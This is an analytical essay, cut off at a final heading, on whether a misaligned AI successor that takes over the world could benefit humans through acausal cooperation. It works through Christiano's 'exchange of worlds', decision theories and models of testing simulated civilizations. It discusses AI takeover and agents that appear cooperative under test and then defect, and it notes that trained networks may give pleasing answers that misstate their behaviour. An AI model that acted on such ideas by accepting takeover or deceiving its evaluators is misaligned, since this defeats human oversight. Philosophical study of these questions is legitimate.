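# Whether AI successors could benefit humans through acausal cooperation

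## What does it mean for an AI successor to be worth something through cooperation?

An AI successor is an AI system, or a civilization of AI systems, that takes over control of most future resources from humans. AI alignment researchers often regard such a takeover as a near-total loss if the AI is misaligned, meaning that its values differ greatly from those its makers intended. A few people in the field argue that humans could still benefit from some misaligned successors through acausal cooperation, in which agents who cannot affect each other both benefit because their decisions are linked. They think that if humans create certain misaligned AIs, or treat them well, agents whom humans will never meet might do their part by serving human values or sparing human lives.

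Suppose an AI feels nothing and wants only to compute more digits of pi, so over a few billion years it uses every star it can reach to power the computation. Someone could still call this good for human values, meaning that by letting the AI take over, humans gained reason to expect (or, on some theories, ensured) that distant agents were doing something similar for us. That claim is strange and may be false, but it doesn't require the AI to feel anything or the digits to be worth having.

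### Standing, preferences and partnership

In a 2018 essay on which misaligned AIs, if any, humans should be content to hand the world to, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two properties that are often conflated. The first is moral standing, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, for instance because one can suffer. The second is having preferences whose satisfaction we would regard as good. An AI could have either without the other. For example, a program that suffers whenever its digit count stalls has moral standing, even though its preferences are worthless. An unconscious optimizer that fills galaxies with happy people has excellent preferences but no moral standing. Christiano thought the relation between the two properties was complex and subtle, and that for the long-run future we mostly care about the preferences.

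Christiano worried that compassion would lead people from arguing, rightly, that we shouldn't mistreat a conscious AI to arguing that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. People who conflate the two claims tend to picture AIs as our children. Christiano instead pictured an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximizing some analogue of profit, and that is better than humans at seeming human. He didn't expect it to do much good by accident. Even if the objects it makes turn out to be conscious, he wrote in the comments, nobody is optimizing their experiences to be valuable.

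In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, Barnett takes a more hopeful view of the AIs themselves. He argues that on various physicalist views of consciousness we should expect AIs to be conscious regardless of their preferences, and that AIs pretrained on human data will largely share our social and moral concepts. He concludes that misaligned AIs have moral value comparable to ours. His first claim concerns the AIs' moral standing, and the second bears on their preferences. If Barnett is right on both, a misaligned AI would be worth something even in a universe that contained nothing else.

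We can test whether an AI's value depends on cooperation by asking whether its takeover would still have value if the rest of reality were empty. The pi-calculator's takeover would not. Any value it has comes from its role as a partner, in that its empowerment goes along with benefits to us from elsewhere. This value depends less on the AI than on the decision to empower it. Two identical pi-calculators might differ in value if humans released one on purpose and the other escaped, because an escape is much weaker evidence of what distant agents deliberately choose.

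Wei Dai, who had earlier proposed one of the decision theories this subject relies on, distinguished between directly and indirectly good successors in the comments on Christiano's essay. A directly good successor does things in our part of the universe that are good by our own values. With an indirectly good successor, handing over control "causes" an aligned AI to get control of some remote part of the universe (the scare quotes are Dai's). Dai asked which kind was more fruitful to investigate. Christiano replied that the distinction made sense and that he was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind.

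Christiano also called the distinction between directly and indirectly good muddled, and suspected that some of it might be only semantic. If you choose as though you didn't yet know whether you would be a human or a pi-calculator, you could describe yourself as caring about both sets of values, which makes the pi-calculator directly good. You could also describe yourself as caring only about human values and cooperating with agents who care about pi, which makes the pi-calculator indirectly good.

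He counted an AI as a good successor only if he would rather hand the world to it than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If we score extinction as 0 and an aligned AI as 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. A directly good successor can produce that much value here, but the pi-calculator produces none here, so all of its value would have to come from elsewhere.

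### What humans could get out of it

"Benefits to us" covers at least three different things.

- **Human values served elsewhere.** Some distant civilization, or the AI that replaced it, spends part of its resources on what humans care about. Nobody on Earth ever notices. This is worth something only to people with universe-wide values, who care what happens in places they can never reach.
- **A simulated humanity released.** Some civilization is running a simulation with humans in it and lets them out, giving them a share of its world or control of it. The beneficiaries are particular people, and they could be us if we are the ones in the simulation.
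- **Humans on Earth spared.** The AI that takes over here leaves the existing population alive, perhaps with some resources of its own.

An argument for one of these three doesn't support the others. Distant partners could build a thousand civilizations that humans would admire while the pi-calculator kills everyone on Earth. The pi-calculator could also leave us the solar system for reasons of its own, even if nobody elsewhere acts on human values. The three also depend on different agents: the first requires distant agents with a reason to help, the second a simulator with a reason to let anyone out of the simulation, and the third a reason for the AI on Earth to hold back.

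Christiano has kept these questions apart. His 2018 essay was mostly about what a successor does with the other stars and galaxies, and he set aside what happens to people on Earth. In a later exchange, reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, he discussed whether an AI would care so little about humans that it kills them all. He distinguished this from a broader cosmopolitanism, roughly the hope that an AI's values would be good for the universe at large.

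### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

All of this relies on a choice made here having some bearing on a choice made where no signal from here will ever arrive. The standard model is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two players who reason alike. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs, with your own listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
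|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each knows that the other thinks in nearly the same way.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects are best. Your act has no effect on the other room, so you assign the other player the same probability p of cooperating whichever act you consider. Your expected payoff is 2p if you cooperate and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 if you defect. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so two followers of CDT both defect and get 1 each.

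Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news, counting what it reveals about other agents. Your own cooperation is evidence that the other player, who thinks like you, is cooperating too. If r is the probability that the two moves match, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r. A follower of EDT therefore cooperates when r is above 75% and defects when it is below. With a 90% match, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2, while with a 60% match, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8.

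That 75% is a fact about this payoff table and nothing deeper. Suppose cooperating costs you c and gives the other player b, and let k be the correlation between you: how much likelier the other is to cooperate given that you cooperate than given that you defect. Then a follower of EDT cooperates when

k × b > c.

In the table above, b is 2 and c is 1, so k has to exceed 0.5, which means a match of more than 75%. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which cooperating costs you $1,000 and brings your twin $1,000,000. There k only has to exceed 0.001, so a match of more than 50.05% is enough. A weak correlation is therefore enough when the recipient gains much more than the helper loses. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal that applies this kind of reasoning to similar agents scattered across a very large universe.

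Agents with no shared history might still make correlated choices if they reason in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species could independently arrive at the same theory of rational choice, much as two working calculators give the same answer to a sum. If one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can be fairly sure the other will too, even if aliens built it on the far side of the universe. Two agents could differ in everything they love and remember and still use the same short piece of reasoning when they face a prisoner's dilemma. The calculator example doesn't establish whether humans and AIs actually share that reasoning.

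### Newcomb's problem and choosing in advance

The same disagreement arises when the other party is a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, you can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A follower of EDT takes one box, since one-boxers expect $990,000 and two-boxers expect $11,000. A follower of CDT takes both, since the contents are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more either way. Here too, EDT favours the cooperative-looking choice once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure, with the prediction in the role of the twin's move.

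Predictors matter because some proposals require more than similarity. In acausal trade, each side models the other and does its part only if the other will too, so each is the other's predictor. Such deals raise a problem that neither CDT nor EDT handles well, as a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. You are dying in the desert. A driver will take you to the city if you'll pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying. Once you're in the city, paying causes nothing good, so a follower of CDT keeps the money. Paying isn't evidence of anything good either, because you already know that you were rescued, so a follower of EDT keeps the money too. The driver predicts this and leaves them both behind. If we value your life at $1,000,000, people who would pay lose about $11,000 on average and people who wouldn't lose about $990,000.

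Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed in 2009, is an attempt to fix this. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to two ideas. The first is to choose a policy, which is a plan for what to do after each possible observation, by asking which one would have looked best before you learned your situation. Someone who chooses that way pays the driver. The second is to treat your choice as fixing the output of an algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. In the dilemma against an exact copy, this leaves only two possible outcomes, mutual cooperation, worth 2, and mutual defection, worth 1.

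Logical decision theory (LDT) is the family of theories that share this second idea. It includes UDT and Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), whose agents ask which output of their decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. Its precursor is Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" from the early 1980s. Hofstadter thought that players who know each other to be equally rational should expect to reach the same answer, and so should pick the answer that is best if everyone picks it. EDT requires less for cooperation, since it can use any correlation between the players' choices, even a partial one.

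An AI that has already taken over is in a position a lot like the hitchhiker's in the city. It has what it wanted and must decide whether to do its half of the deal. An AI that follows UDT might do so, but one that follows EDT and has already learned everything relevant might not. Anyone arguing for acausal cooperation therefore has to specify whose decision theory they mean, because our own determines whether we have any reason to cooperate, while the existence of partners depends on theirs. Christiano's proposal for an exchange of worlds between civilizations relies on UDT mainly as a guide to what humans should do.

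### Is any of this the right way to choose?

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one, according to *Survey Results*. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, the split was 73% to 21%, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks down the same data by specialism. That is a small group, but anyone who relies on acausal cooperation disagrees with most of the specialists in it.

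The best reason on the causal side is that the boxes are already full or empty, and nothing you do now will change them. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) tries to make this vivid by describing predictors that someone could build today, which use ordinary statistical patterns and are accurate enough for EDT and CDT to conflict. He thinks that once people see how such a predictor works, they will agree that taking both boxes is rational, and he applies the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma. Applied to AI successors, the argument would be that distant civilizations will do the same thing whatever we choose, so we would gain nothing by giving up a galaxy here.

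Neal allows one exception, for near-perfect prediction. He argues that it would require simulating the person's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness you could not then tell whether you were the real participant or the simulated one. Your choice might therefore determine whether the box is filled, and in that case he holds that CDT favours taking only one box.

One objection to CDT is that one-boxers are much more likely than two-boxers to leave with a million dollars. *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue, echoes this objection, known as "Why ain'cha rich?", and traces it to Lewis. Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a theory isn't at fault for doing badly in a rigged game. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this game isn't rigged, because the predictor pays for a choice regardless of how people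 reach it.

Soares and Fallenstein add an argument that doesn't depend on who gets rich. If a follower of CDT knows she is about to be copied and made to play against the copy, then by CDT's standards she should first rewrite her decision procedure so that she'll cooperate, because the rewrite will cause both copies to get 2 instead of 1. A theory looks unstable if its followers should, by its own standards, abandon it. But the rewritten agent cooperates only with copies and predictors that come after the rewrite, and still treats anything that branched off earlier as causally independent. That limit matters a good deal for cooperation with distant civilizations, because no edit made on Earth will affect them. An AI that starts out with CDT and improves itself would not obviously come to cooperate with any of them.

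EDT has a problem case too. Soares and Fallenstein describe a wealthy trading agent that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. He has resolved to ask for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. Once the request arrives, paying is good news, because it means there is no scandal. So an agent that follows EDT pays, and loses $100 million in 996 cases out of 1,000. An agent that refuses loses nothing in those cases and faces the same risk of scandal. Anyone who wants to help distant agents because helping would be good news about those agents needs to explain how this differs from paying the researcher, which is good news but doesn't make a scandal less likely.

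Followers of LDT refuse to pay because they distinguish what depends on their reasoning from what is merely correlated with it. If two calculators both happen to be pink, repainting one would not change the colour of the other. But it is hard to say what depends on what. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the Yudkowsky and Soares paper for a journal, complains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory leaves its counterfactuals unspecified. An FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output from its actual one, and then work out how the world would differ. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. On that reading, if FDT favoured two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

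Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They think the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. They may be right, but the gap is more than a technicality for AI successors. To say what distant civilizations would do if humans chose differently, you need to know which of them count as running the same procedure, and LDT does not yet have a rule for that.

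Schwarz also doubts that the cooperators do better. When people face two transparent boxes, both full, those who take both leave richer than those who take one. A more ordinary way to get twins to cooperate is to have them care about each other. If each player in the table above values the other's payoff as much as her own, cooperating scores 4 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, while defecting scores 3 and 2. A follower of CDT then cooperates without having to reason about correlation.

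Kindness and acausal reasoning can recommend the same act, which somewhat complicates the idea of an indirectly good successor. Christiano had said that he found the golden rule compelling and would extend it to aliens. Dai asked him whether someone who values aliens for their own sake and also uses UDT is counting the same intuition twice and ending up too nice. Christiano answered that learning that decision theory captured the intuition would partly screen off the intuition as evidence about his values, though he might endorse some of the double counting. So if someone feels drawn to let the pi-calculator have its stars, and that feeling is a rough way of tracking what distant partners would do in return, they can't also count it in full as a reason to care about pi.

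## How could handing the world to an alien civilization benefit the one that gives it up?

Christiano wrote his 2018 essay partly to argue that a misaligned AI could be a good successor, contrary to a view he often met among alignment researchers. His example, which nobody could build today, was a whole alien civilization that evolved inside a computer. It counts as misaligned because its makers didn't choose its values. He argued on moral grounds that handing it the world could still be better than accepting a 10% chance of extinction. He then argued that civilizations that all did this would in effect be swapping worlds, and that all of them could benefit. He thought that if any misaligned AI would be a good successor, many probably would be, and it would be important to work out which.

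### The golden rule applied to aliens

The moral argument starts from the golden rule. People often say the rule appeals to us because we deal with each other repeatedly, so those we treat well can treat us well later. Christiano thought there was more to it, because he felt strongly inclined to relieve suffering in abject poverty and on factory farms, where those he helped could offer him little in return. He wanted to help them largely because he would have wanted their help if the positions were reversed. He felt similarly about aliens, and would hesitate to let the people of Earth ruin the people of Alpha Centauri for many of the same reasons he would object to one country ruining another.

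If alignment is difficult, we may be in roughly the same position with a misaligned AI as we would be with those aliens. We have all the power because we got here first. We could use it to refuse to build any misaligned AI, but refusing might carry a significant risk of extinction, or of an AI that nobody would be happy with. What Christiano calls a "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand control to something utterly alien.

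One difficulty is that the AI doesn't exist yet. If we ruin Alpha Centauri, someone there is worse off, but if we never build the AI, there is no one to be worse off. Christiano (2014), in *The golden rule*, had already extended the rule in this direction by treating people's preferences about coming into existence as he would treat his own. He acknowledged that the preferences of people who don't exist are a problem for this view. Someone who rejects this extension can agree with him about Alpha Centauri and still feel no obligation to a civilization that will exist only if we make it.

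Following the golden rule also brings us no benefit in return. At most, the rule establishes that giving up the world would be right. Christiano said he would find the argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same distribution over possible civilizations as humans did, so that it was a matter of luck which civilization was the maker and which was in the computer. He thought there were almost certainly differences in reality, which left him confused about how much the argument showed.

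### An exchange of worlds

Christiano's other argument, which he warned was crazy, does offer something in return. It begins with a strange way of building an AI:

1. Simulate the Earth.
2. Wait, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces intelligent beings with a civilization.
3. When that civilization is slightly less mature than ours, show its members the real world and give them control of it.

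Christiano's reason for giving the world to a civilization less mature than our own was that its members would run on computers, perhaps at a thousand times our speed, so they would quickly overtake us once they had control. They would have a much larger effective population, and an ecological disaster couldn't starve them. They would also be in a better position to deal with any AI they built, because it wouldn't think much faster than they did. He compared these advantages to what humans would gain from an efficient way to upload their own brains.

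The benefit of the exchange comes entirely from those advantages. If the released aliens faced the same 10% chance of extinction that we do, swapping worlds would not reduce the overall risk. One commenter worried that the simulated civilization might build its own AI, aligned or not, before being released, but that stopping the simulation earlier might leave it no time to make any decision useful to us. Another asked what the simulation was supposed to achieve, given that mind uploading would do much the same thing. A reader might add that a species able to rerun the evolution of its planet would just upload itself and keep its home. This criticism of the plan seems right. Christiano agreed that the plan was a "hideously intractable" way to make an AI, and he used it only to ask whether a misaligned AI could in principle be worth releasing.

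If every civilization followed the plan, the result would be what Christiano described as an interstellar shuffle, in which each civilization abandons its home and gets a new one, without travelling, through another civilization's simulation. Humans hand the Earth and everything reachable from it to aliens they have simulated, while a distant species hands its own world to beings like humans that it has simulated. The shuffle does nothing to spare the people who live on Earth. It benefits the simulated humans, who are released from the distant computer, and if they go on to do what we would have done, human values are also served there.

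For humans on Earth to count this as a benefit of their own choice, they need a decision theory that links the two places. Christiano thought that the swap made sense under UDT, which here means comparing policies as they look before you know whether you are on a real planet or in an alien computer. If beings like you hand over their worlds, and others reward them for it, then some of you lose a planet and others gain one. If beings like you keep their worlds, the ones on planets take a 10% chance of extinction and the ones in computers stay there. (Christiano also gave a version meant for causal decision theorists.)

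The exchange requires other civilizations to exist. *AI creation and the cosmic host* gives two main reasons to think that powerful civilizations or simulators probably do. First, we may be living in a simulation, in which case there is at least one simulator. Second, if the universe is open or flat, looks the same everywhere on large scales and has a simple topology, then it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilizations. A finite universe could still be large enough to contain many. But the exchange also requires some of these civilizations to simulate creatures like us and be willing to let them out, and we can infer little about how many would from the size of the universe.

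### What happens when some civilizations don't take part

Not every civilization would follow the plan. Christiano noted that nice civilizations would then give up their planets, while mean ones would keep theirs and receive new ones. He said this transfer could be acceptable under some moral views, but not under many others.

A simple model makes the size of the problem clearer, using illustrative numbers that are not Christiano's. A civilization's home is everything it could eventually control. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* calls this a "universe-shard", meaning all that we could reach before cosmic expansion or well-defended aliens stopped us. A home that goes to your civilization is worth 1 to you. Keeping your own home and taking the gamble on AI is worth 0.9.

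Suppose a fraction n of civilizations hand over their homes to any civilization that appears in their simulations, and every civilization is equally likely to appear. The generous ones then give away n homes per civilization, spread evenly across the population. Every civilization therefore expects to receive n homes, whether or not it gives up its own. A generous civilization expects only those n homes, while a selfish one also keeps its gamble, worth 0.9, for a total of 0.9 + n. If n is 0.5, a generous civilization expects 0.5 and a selfish one expects 1.4.

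The average over all civilizations is 0.9 + 0.1n, which is higher than 0.9 because the exchange lets more homes escape the 10% risk. But the selfish civilizations collect all of that gain and some of what the generous ones had. Unless more than 90% of civilizations take part, the generous ones would have done better to keep their homes.

Christiano's remedy was to test the simulated civilization before letting it out. Since you are running the simulation, you can check whether its members would give control to simulated aliens rather than risk extinction, and release them only if they would. Civilizations that follow this rule are cooperators. If they make no mistakes, then per civilization, the n homes given up go to the n cooperators who gave them up, so each cooperator expects exactly 1 home. Everyone else still expects 0.9, so cooperators now do better whatever n is.

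Mistakes change this. Suppose the test passes every cooperator and also wrongly passes a fraction f of the others. The n homes are now divided among n + f(1 − n) civilizations, and each cooperator expects

n / (n + f(1 − n)).

This is greater than 0.9 only when

f < (1/9) × n / (1 − n).

| Share who hand over their homes (n) | What each of them expects with no test | What each of the others expects with no test | Highest error rate (f) at which cooperators break even |
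|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.11% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.40 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.80 | 100% |

In other words, at least 90% of the civilizations that get out have to be cooperators. This is easy when most civilizations cooperate. When few do, many of those that pass even a good test are impostors, just as many positive results from a good test for a rare disease are false alarms. Christiano wrote that, apart from the resources needed to run more simulations, the calculation didn't depend much on how many civilizations take the deal. In this model, that is true only if the test is close to perfect.

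Wrongly rejecting some cooperators leaves the average cooperator no worse off, because the homes go to the cooperators that pass. If the test passes a fraction t of cooperators, the condition becomes a limit on f/t, so a test that turns away half the cooperators is an improvement if it cuts the number of impostors by more than half. But such a test would make each cooperator's outcome depend more on chance, and simulators would need more attempts to find someone to release.

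The limit also depends on how bad the alternative is. If the gamble is worth only 0.5, then only half of those released have to be cooperators, and with n at 10% the test can wrongly pass up to 11% of non-cooperators instead of 1.2%. So a civilization that has almost no hope of solving alignment can accept a much less reliable test.

The limit also depends on how much we value a home that goes to an impostor. The model counts such a home as worth nothing to us, but an alien civilization might do some good with it by human standards. If that makes it worth half as much to us as a home of our own, the limit at n = 10% rises from 1.2% to 2.8%. If the impostors fill it with suffering, so that we would rather it were empty, counting it as minus 1 lowers the limit to about 0.6%.

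Some people think we know too little about how ancestry shapes a civilization's distant future to expect humans to do better with a galaxy than evolved aliens would. If they are right, an impostor's home is worth nearly 1 to us and we barely need the test. Others reply that we share far more background with our descendants and have some influence over what they do. Either way, 0.9 is a high bar. On the scale in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, a future can lose more than 5% of its possible value and still be a "weak utopia", at least as good as a universe-shard full of glorious human civilizations, and some of those utopias would be worth less than 0.9.

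### Testing for cooperators

Commenters on Christiano's essay debated at length whether anyone could build a test this accurate. One began by pointing out that the test should look for civilizations that check the ones they release, rather than for niceness. A species that gives its world to whoever it happens to simulate, which game theorists would call a CooperateBot, would pass any simple test of generosity. But if you give your home to a CooperateBot, it may give that home to anyone, which is no better than picking a random civilization yourself.

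Those civilizations should in turn be looking for civilizations that check, and so on. The commenter described the result as complex nested inference. We learn about the aliens by simulating small versions of them, and they learn about other species, and indirectly about us, in the same way. Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to the results of computations before running them, gives a hint about how to reason here, but the commenter thought its guarantees were weak. The number of useful data points grows at best with the logarithm of the size of the civilization you want to predict, so squaring that size at most doubles the evidence.

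Christiano thought a simpler rule, which he called scheme X, would be enough. Under this rule, you release the simulated people with a probability equal to your estimate of the chance that a civilization of them would run scheme X. If you are 70% sure that they would, you release them with a 70% chance. If they come up with a cleverer idea of their own, you can judge it when you see it, and an idea nearly the same as scheme X is probably fine.

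The commenter objected that this definition is circular, because scheme X appears in its own description. If two species will each release the other only if the other would release it, the rule is satisfied whether both say yes or both say no, so something other than the rule has to settle which happens. The commenter thought a formal definition was probably possible but would take work. Christiano agreed that he couldn't define scheme X formally, but replied that we don't need to, because we can watch someone building an AI and see whether they are following it. This is plausible for species that think a lot like us, since we can recognize a promise or an auction in a foreign country without a formal definition of either. But two species with very different ideas of fairness may not recognize the same things as scheme X, and each may then conclude that the other is only pretending to follow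 it.

Size is also a problem, because a civilization we simulate perfectly uses less computing power than we have, and any civilization it simulates perfectly uses even less. The commenter concluded that exact simulation can pass control only to smaller civilizations. If each level has half the computing power of the one above, the tenth level down has less than a thousandth of ours. Two civilizations of equal size can't check each other this way, since each would have to contain a full copy of the other, including the other's copy of it.

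So at least one side has to predict the other without fully simulating it. The commenter pointed out that we couldn't just simulate the aliens up to the moment they hand over control, because by then they would already be running simulations of their own, and the results would be shaping what they thought and did. We would have to predict their behaviour in a situation we couldn't reproduce, which takes an understanding of alien evolution and societies that we don't have. The commenter guessed that the problem might be about as hard as alignment, because anyone who could make such predictions might be able to use them to align an AI that came out of an evolutionary simulation.

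Christiano replied that we can fake the parts of a simulation that need the most computation. Suppose that a simulated scientist spends a decade on a huge computation and then reads the result. Instead of running the computation, we can give her an invented result, see what she does, and then try again with a different one. In his view, simulating a person who thinks she has seen the result of a huge computation takes about as much computing power as simulating any other person. Anyone able to rerun evolution could do this very many times, varying the conditions and watching how individuals and groups respond. They could probably also recruit some of the aliens to explain which features of the situation mattered and how the aliens' leaders were likely to decide. He added that the aliens would be no smarter than we are, and that creating them sounded far harder than understanding them.

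I read this exchange as a draw, with each side ahead on a different point. Christiano arguably wins on computing power, because fake results do seem to get around the problem of size. But he doesn't give an error rate, which the model above depends on. If a tenth of civilizations cooperate, the test can pass at most 1.2% of those that don't. Human institutions that try to predict how people will use great power once they have it don't come close to that accuracy. The comparison may be unfair, though, because these institutions can't reset a candidate and test her in ten thousand elections.

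Deception is the hardest part to assess. Christiano noted that his case depends on how well the simulators can gauge intentions, and on whether a civilization could look nice and then defect. If the aliens can't tell whether they are in a simulation, keeping up the pretence to the end means losing their home if their planet is real. But a species could make every preparation for the handover, hoping that simulators would release it at that stage, and then back out if nobody did. Simulators who stop the test before the last step can't distinguish such a species from one that would cooperate. To continue the test through the last step, they have to fake the whole process convincingly.

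### Following control from one civilization to the next

The same commenter also suggested modeling the exchange as a network in which each possible civilization is a point. Each arrow from one civilization to another is labeled with the probability that the first hands control to the second. Other arrows lead to end states where control stops moving because the civilization has died out, built an aligned AI or prevented misaligned AI in some other way. Mathematicians call such a network a Markov chain. Google's PageRank similarly ranks web pages by how much time a person clicking links at random would spend on each.

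In this picture, a civilization that knows little about the others has to divide its arrows so that as much probability as possible flows into good end states, especially ones like those we would reach by aligning AI ourselves. One strategy is to form a clique. The commenter listed three conditions for its members: enough of them have some chance of solving alignment, those who fail mostly pass control to other members, and outsiders can recognize a member without simulating it in detail. The commenter doubted that this was the best possible strategy, but it shows how cooperators might identify members with a simple test if they choose some conspicuous feature as the mark of membership. An impostor could copy the feature unless only a real cooperator would have it.

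Mistakes also add up in a network, which is easy to miss when considering a single swap. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each civilization in a clique has a 20% chance of building an aligned AI and a 2% chance of dying out, and otherwise passes control on. If control never leaves the clique, it reaches an aligned AI 91% of the time, slightly better than the 90% gamble, after changing hands three or four times on average. If one handover in ten instead goes to an outsider who does nothing we value, the chance of a good ending falls to 67%. The chance stays above 90% only if fewer than about 0.3% of handovers go to such outsiders.

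Christiano's assumptions are more favorable than this, because he expected civilizations that run on computers to find alignment easier. If they nearly always succeed, control moves only once, as in the single swap. The speed and safety of digital civilizations are therefore both the source of the gain and a limit on how far an error can spread.

### What the exchange would cost

Christiano thought you could carry out the procedure without simulating a civilization nearly as large as your own on computers nearly as large as your own, which would take an enormous amount of computation. You could instead try to guess slightly in advance whether a civilization was going to be nice by simulating many individuals or groups as they made the most important decisions. He suggested that if the simulated beings were humans, you might predict what the modern world would do without ever simulating a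 population of more than 100,000.

He did accept that the search takes more resources if fewer civilizations would take the deal. If only 10% would, finding one to release takes about ten attempts, and so ten times the resources. In the model, the exchange gains each cooperator 0.1 of a home, so each of those attempts has to use less than 1% of a home's resources. That is a very large amount if a home is billions of galaxies, but the civilization has to make the attempts before it owns them, using what one planet can produce while it is also trying not to go extinct.

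Running the simulations might itself be dangerous. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, warns that civilizations which develop technology for simulating their ancestors may give their own simulators reason to shut them down. One obvious reason would be the computing power required, because simulators who run a civilization must also run any simulations it creates. On Christiano's account, by contrast, trying to evolve aliens gets a simulated civilization released. Which of these happens depends on the simulators' purpose. Simulators looking for a partner would welcome the attempt, but historians or game designers might see only a large increase in the computing power they need.

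Christiano also considered whether the shuffle would itself be a moral catastrophe, since people may prefer to go on living in their own universe than in some weird alien simulation. He was sceptical of this objection. In the model, however, even a mild preference could cancel the benefit. The gain is only 0.1 of a home, so it disappears if people value a life that starts in an alien computer at 10% less than the life they would have had. If the gamble were worth only 0.5, they would benefit as long as they valued that life at more than half of the one they would have had.

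I expect many readers would worry more about the civilizations that fail the test than the ones that pass. With n at 10%, simulators create and reject nine for each one they release. If simulated beings can suffer, rerunning evolution means rerunning its famines, parasites and wars, and restarting the program means killing everyone in it. A Sentience Institute review starts from the premise that simulation technology is likely both to pose catastrophic risks and to offer ways to reduce them, and this procedure would do both. Christiano's less resource-intensive tests would involve fewer beings. Simulators could also keep the rejected civilizations running, though this would take more resources and those civilizations would still not be given a world.

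### Does the successor have to be like us?

The shuffle works best when the AI comes from the same distribution as its makers, and Christiano asked how exact the match had to be. The planets in a simulation might be 10% smaller or larger on average than real ones. Programmers who can't wait for intelligence to evolve by chance might choose random events that favour it, or run a smaller population for more generations. His weak intuition was that none of this makes a big moral difference, because goodness probably doesn't depend on such detailed facts about a civilization.

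Christiano thought that the exchange was more sensitive to details than the golden rule was. To find out whether a civilization would give up its world, you have to see what it does in conditions like those that civilizations outside any simulation face. Its members don't have to have evolved in a physically plausible way, but they have to believe that they did. Programmers could evolve them by some shortcut and then put them on a planet with a convincing fossil record and sky. He remarked that we don't know whether our own history and sky are real.

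The exchange also requires that beings like us appear in other civilizations' simulations about as often as they do on real planets. If simulators prefer species that evolve quickly, and ours evolved slowly, creatures like us might be only 80% as common in simulations as outside them. We would then expect 0.8 homes back for each one we give away, even if every test is perfect, which is worse than the gamble at 0.9. Shortcuts that don't affect the aliens' moral value could therefore still make the exchange a bad deal for some civilizations.

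Another commenter proposed that a successor is good if you could imagine wanting what it wants after changing only inessential facts about yourself. This test of similarity doesn't mention planets, but it's hard to decide which facts are essential. If the only essential fact is whether the successor would take part in the shuffle, very alien minds qualify, but if it must share a long list of virtues with us, few do. Others suspected that Christiano's example worked only because readers imagine that the simulated aliens share many human values and so are more or less aligned already.

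AI developers train neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. They adjust the parameters step by step until the network predicts human writing well, then adjust them further so that it does well at tasks they have chosen. The resulting system is not an evolved civilization. It has no home planet, and it never had to choose between risking extinction and handing its world to strangers.

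The exchange fails when the AIs are trained rather than evolved. Evolved civilizations can swap worlds because each of them can be in either position: some are on planets deciding whom to release, and others like them are in computers hoping for release. Trained AIs start only in computers. If every civilization hands its world to the neural network it has trained, all the worlds go to trained AIs and no evolved civilization gets one back. In the model, each civilization gives up a gamble worth 0.9 and expects 0 in return. Under UDT, a civilization should avoid such a policy, however well it would have worked with evolved aliens.

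Neural networks are also harder to test than simulated aliens. You can watch what simulated aliens do when they believe they are on a real planet with everything at stake, but there is no comparable natural situation in which to watch a neural network. You can describe one to it and ask what it would do, but its developers have trained it to give answers that people like, so a pleasant answer is poor evidence of how it would use a galaxy.

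Neural networks learn from human writing, so in some ways they may be more like us than evolved aliens would be. This similarity could help with the golden rule, or make an AI more likely to do things that we would value directly. But it doesn't supply the missing half of the swap, in which the AI gives something in return. A trained AI would have worlds to give only after taking over from its makers, so it could take part only if it would then give some of what it had gained to beings in our position.

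## Does the argument work for someone who counts only causal effects?

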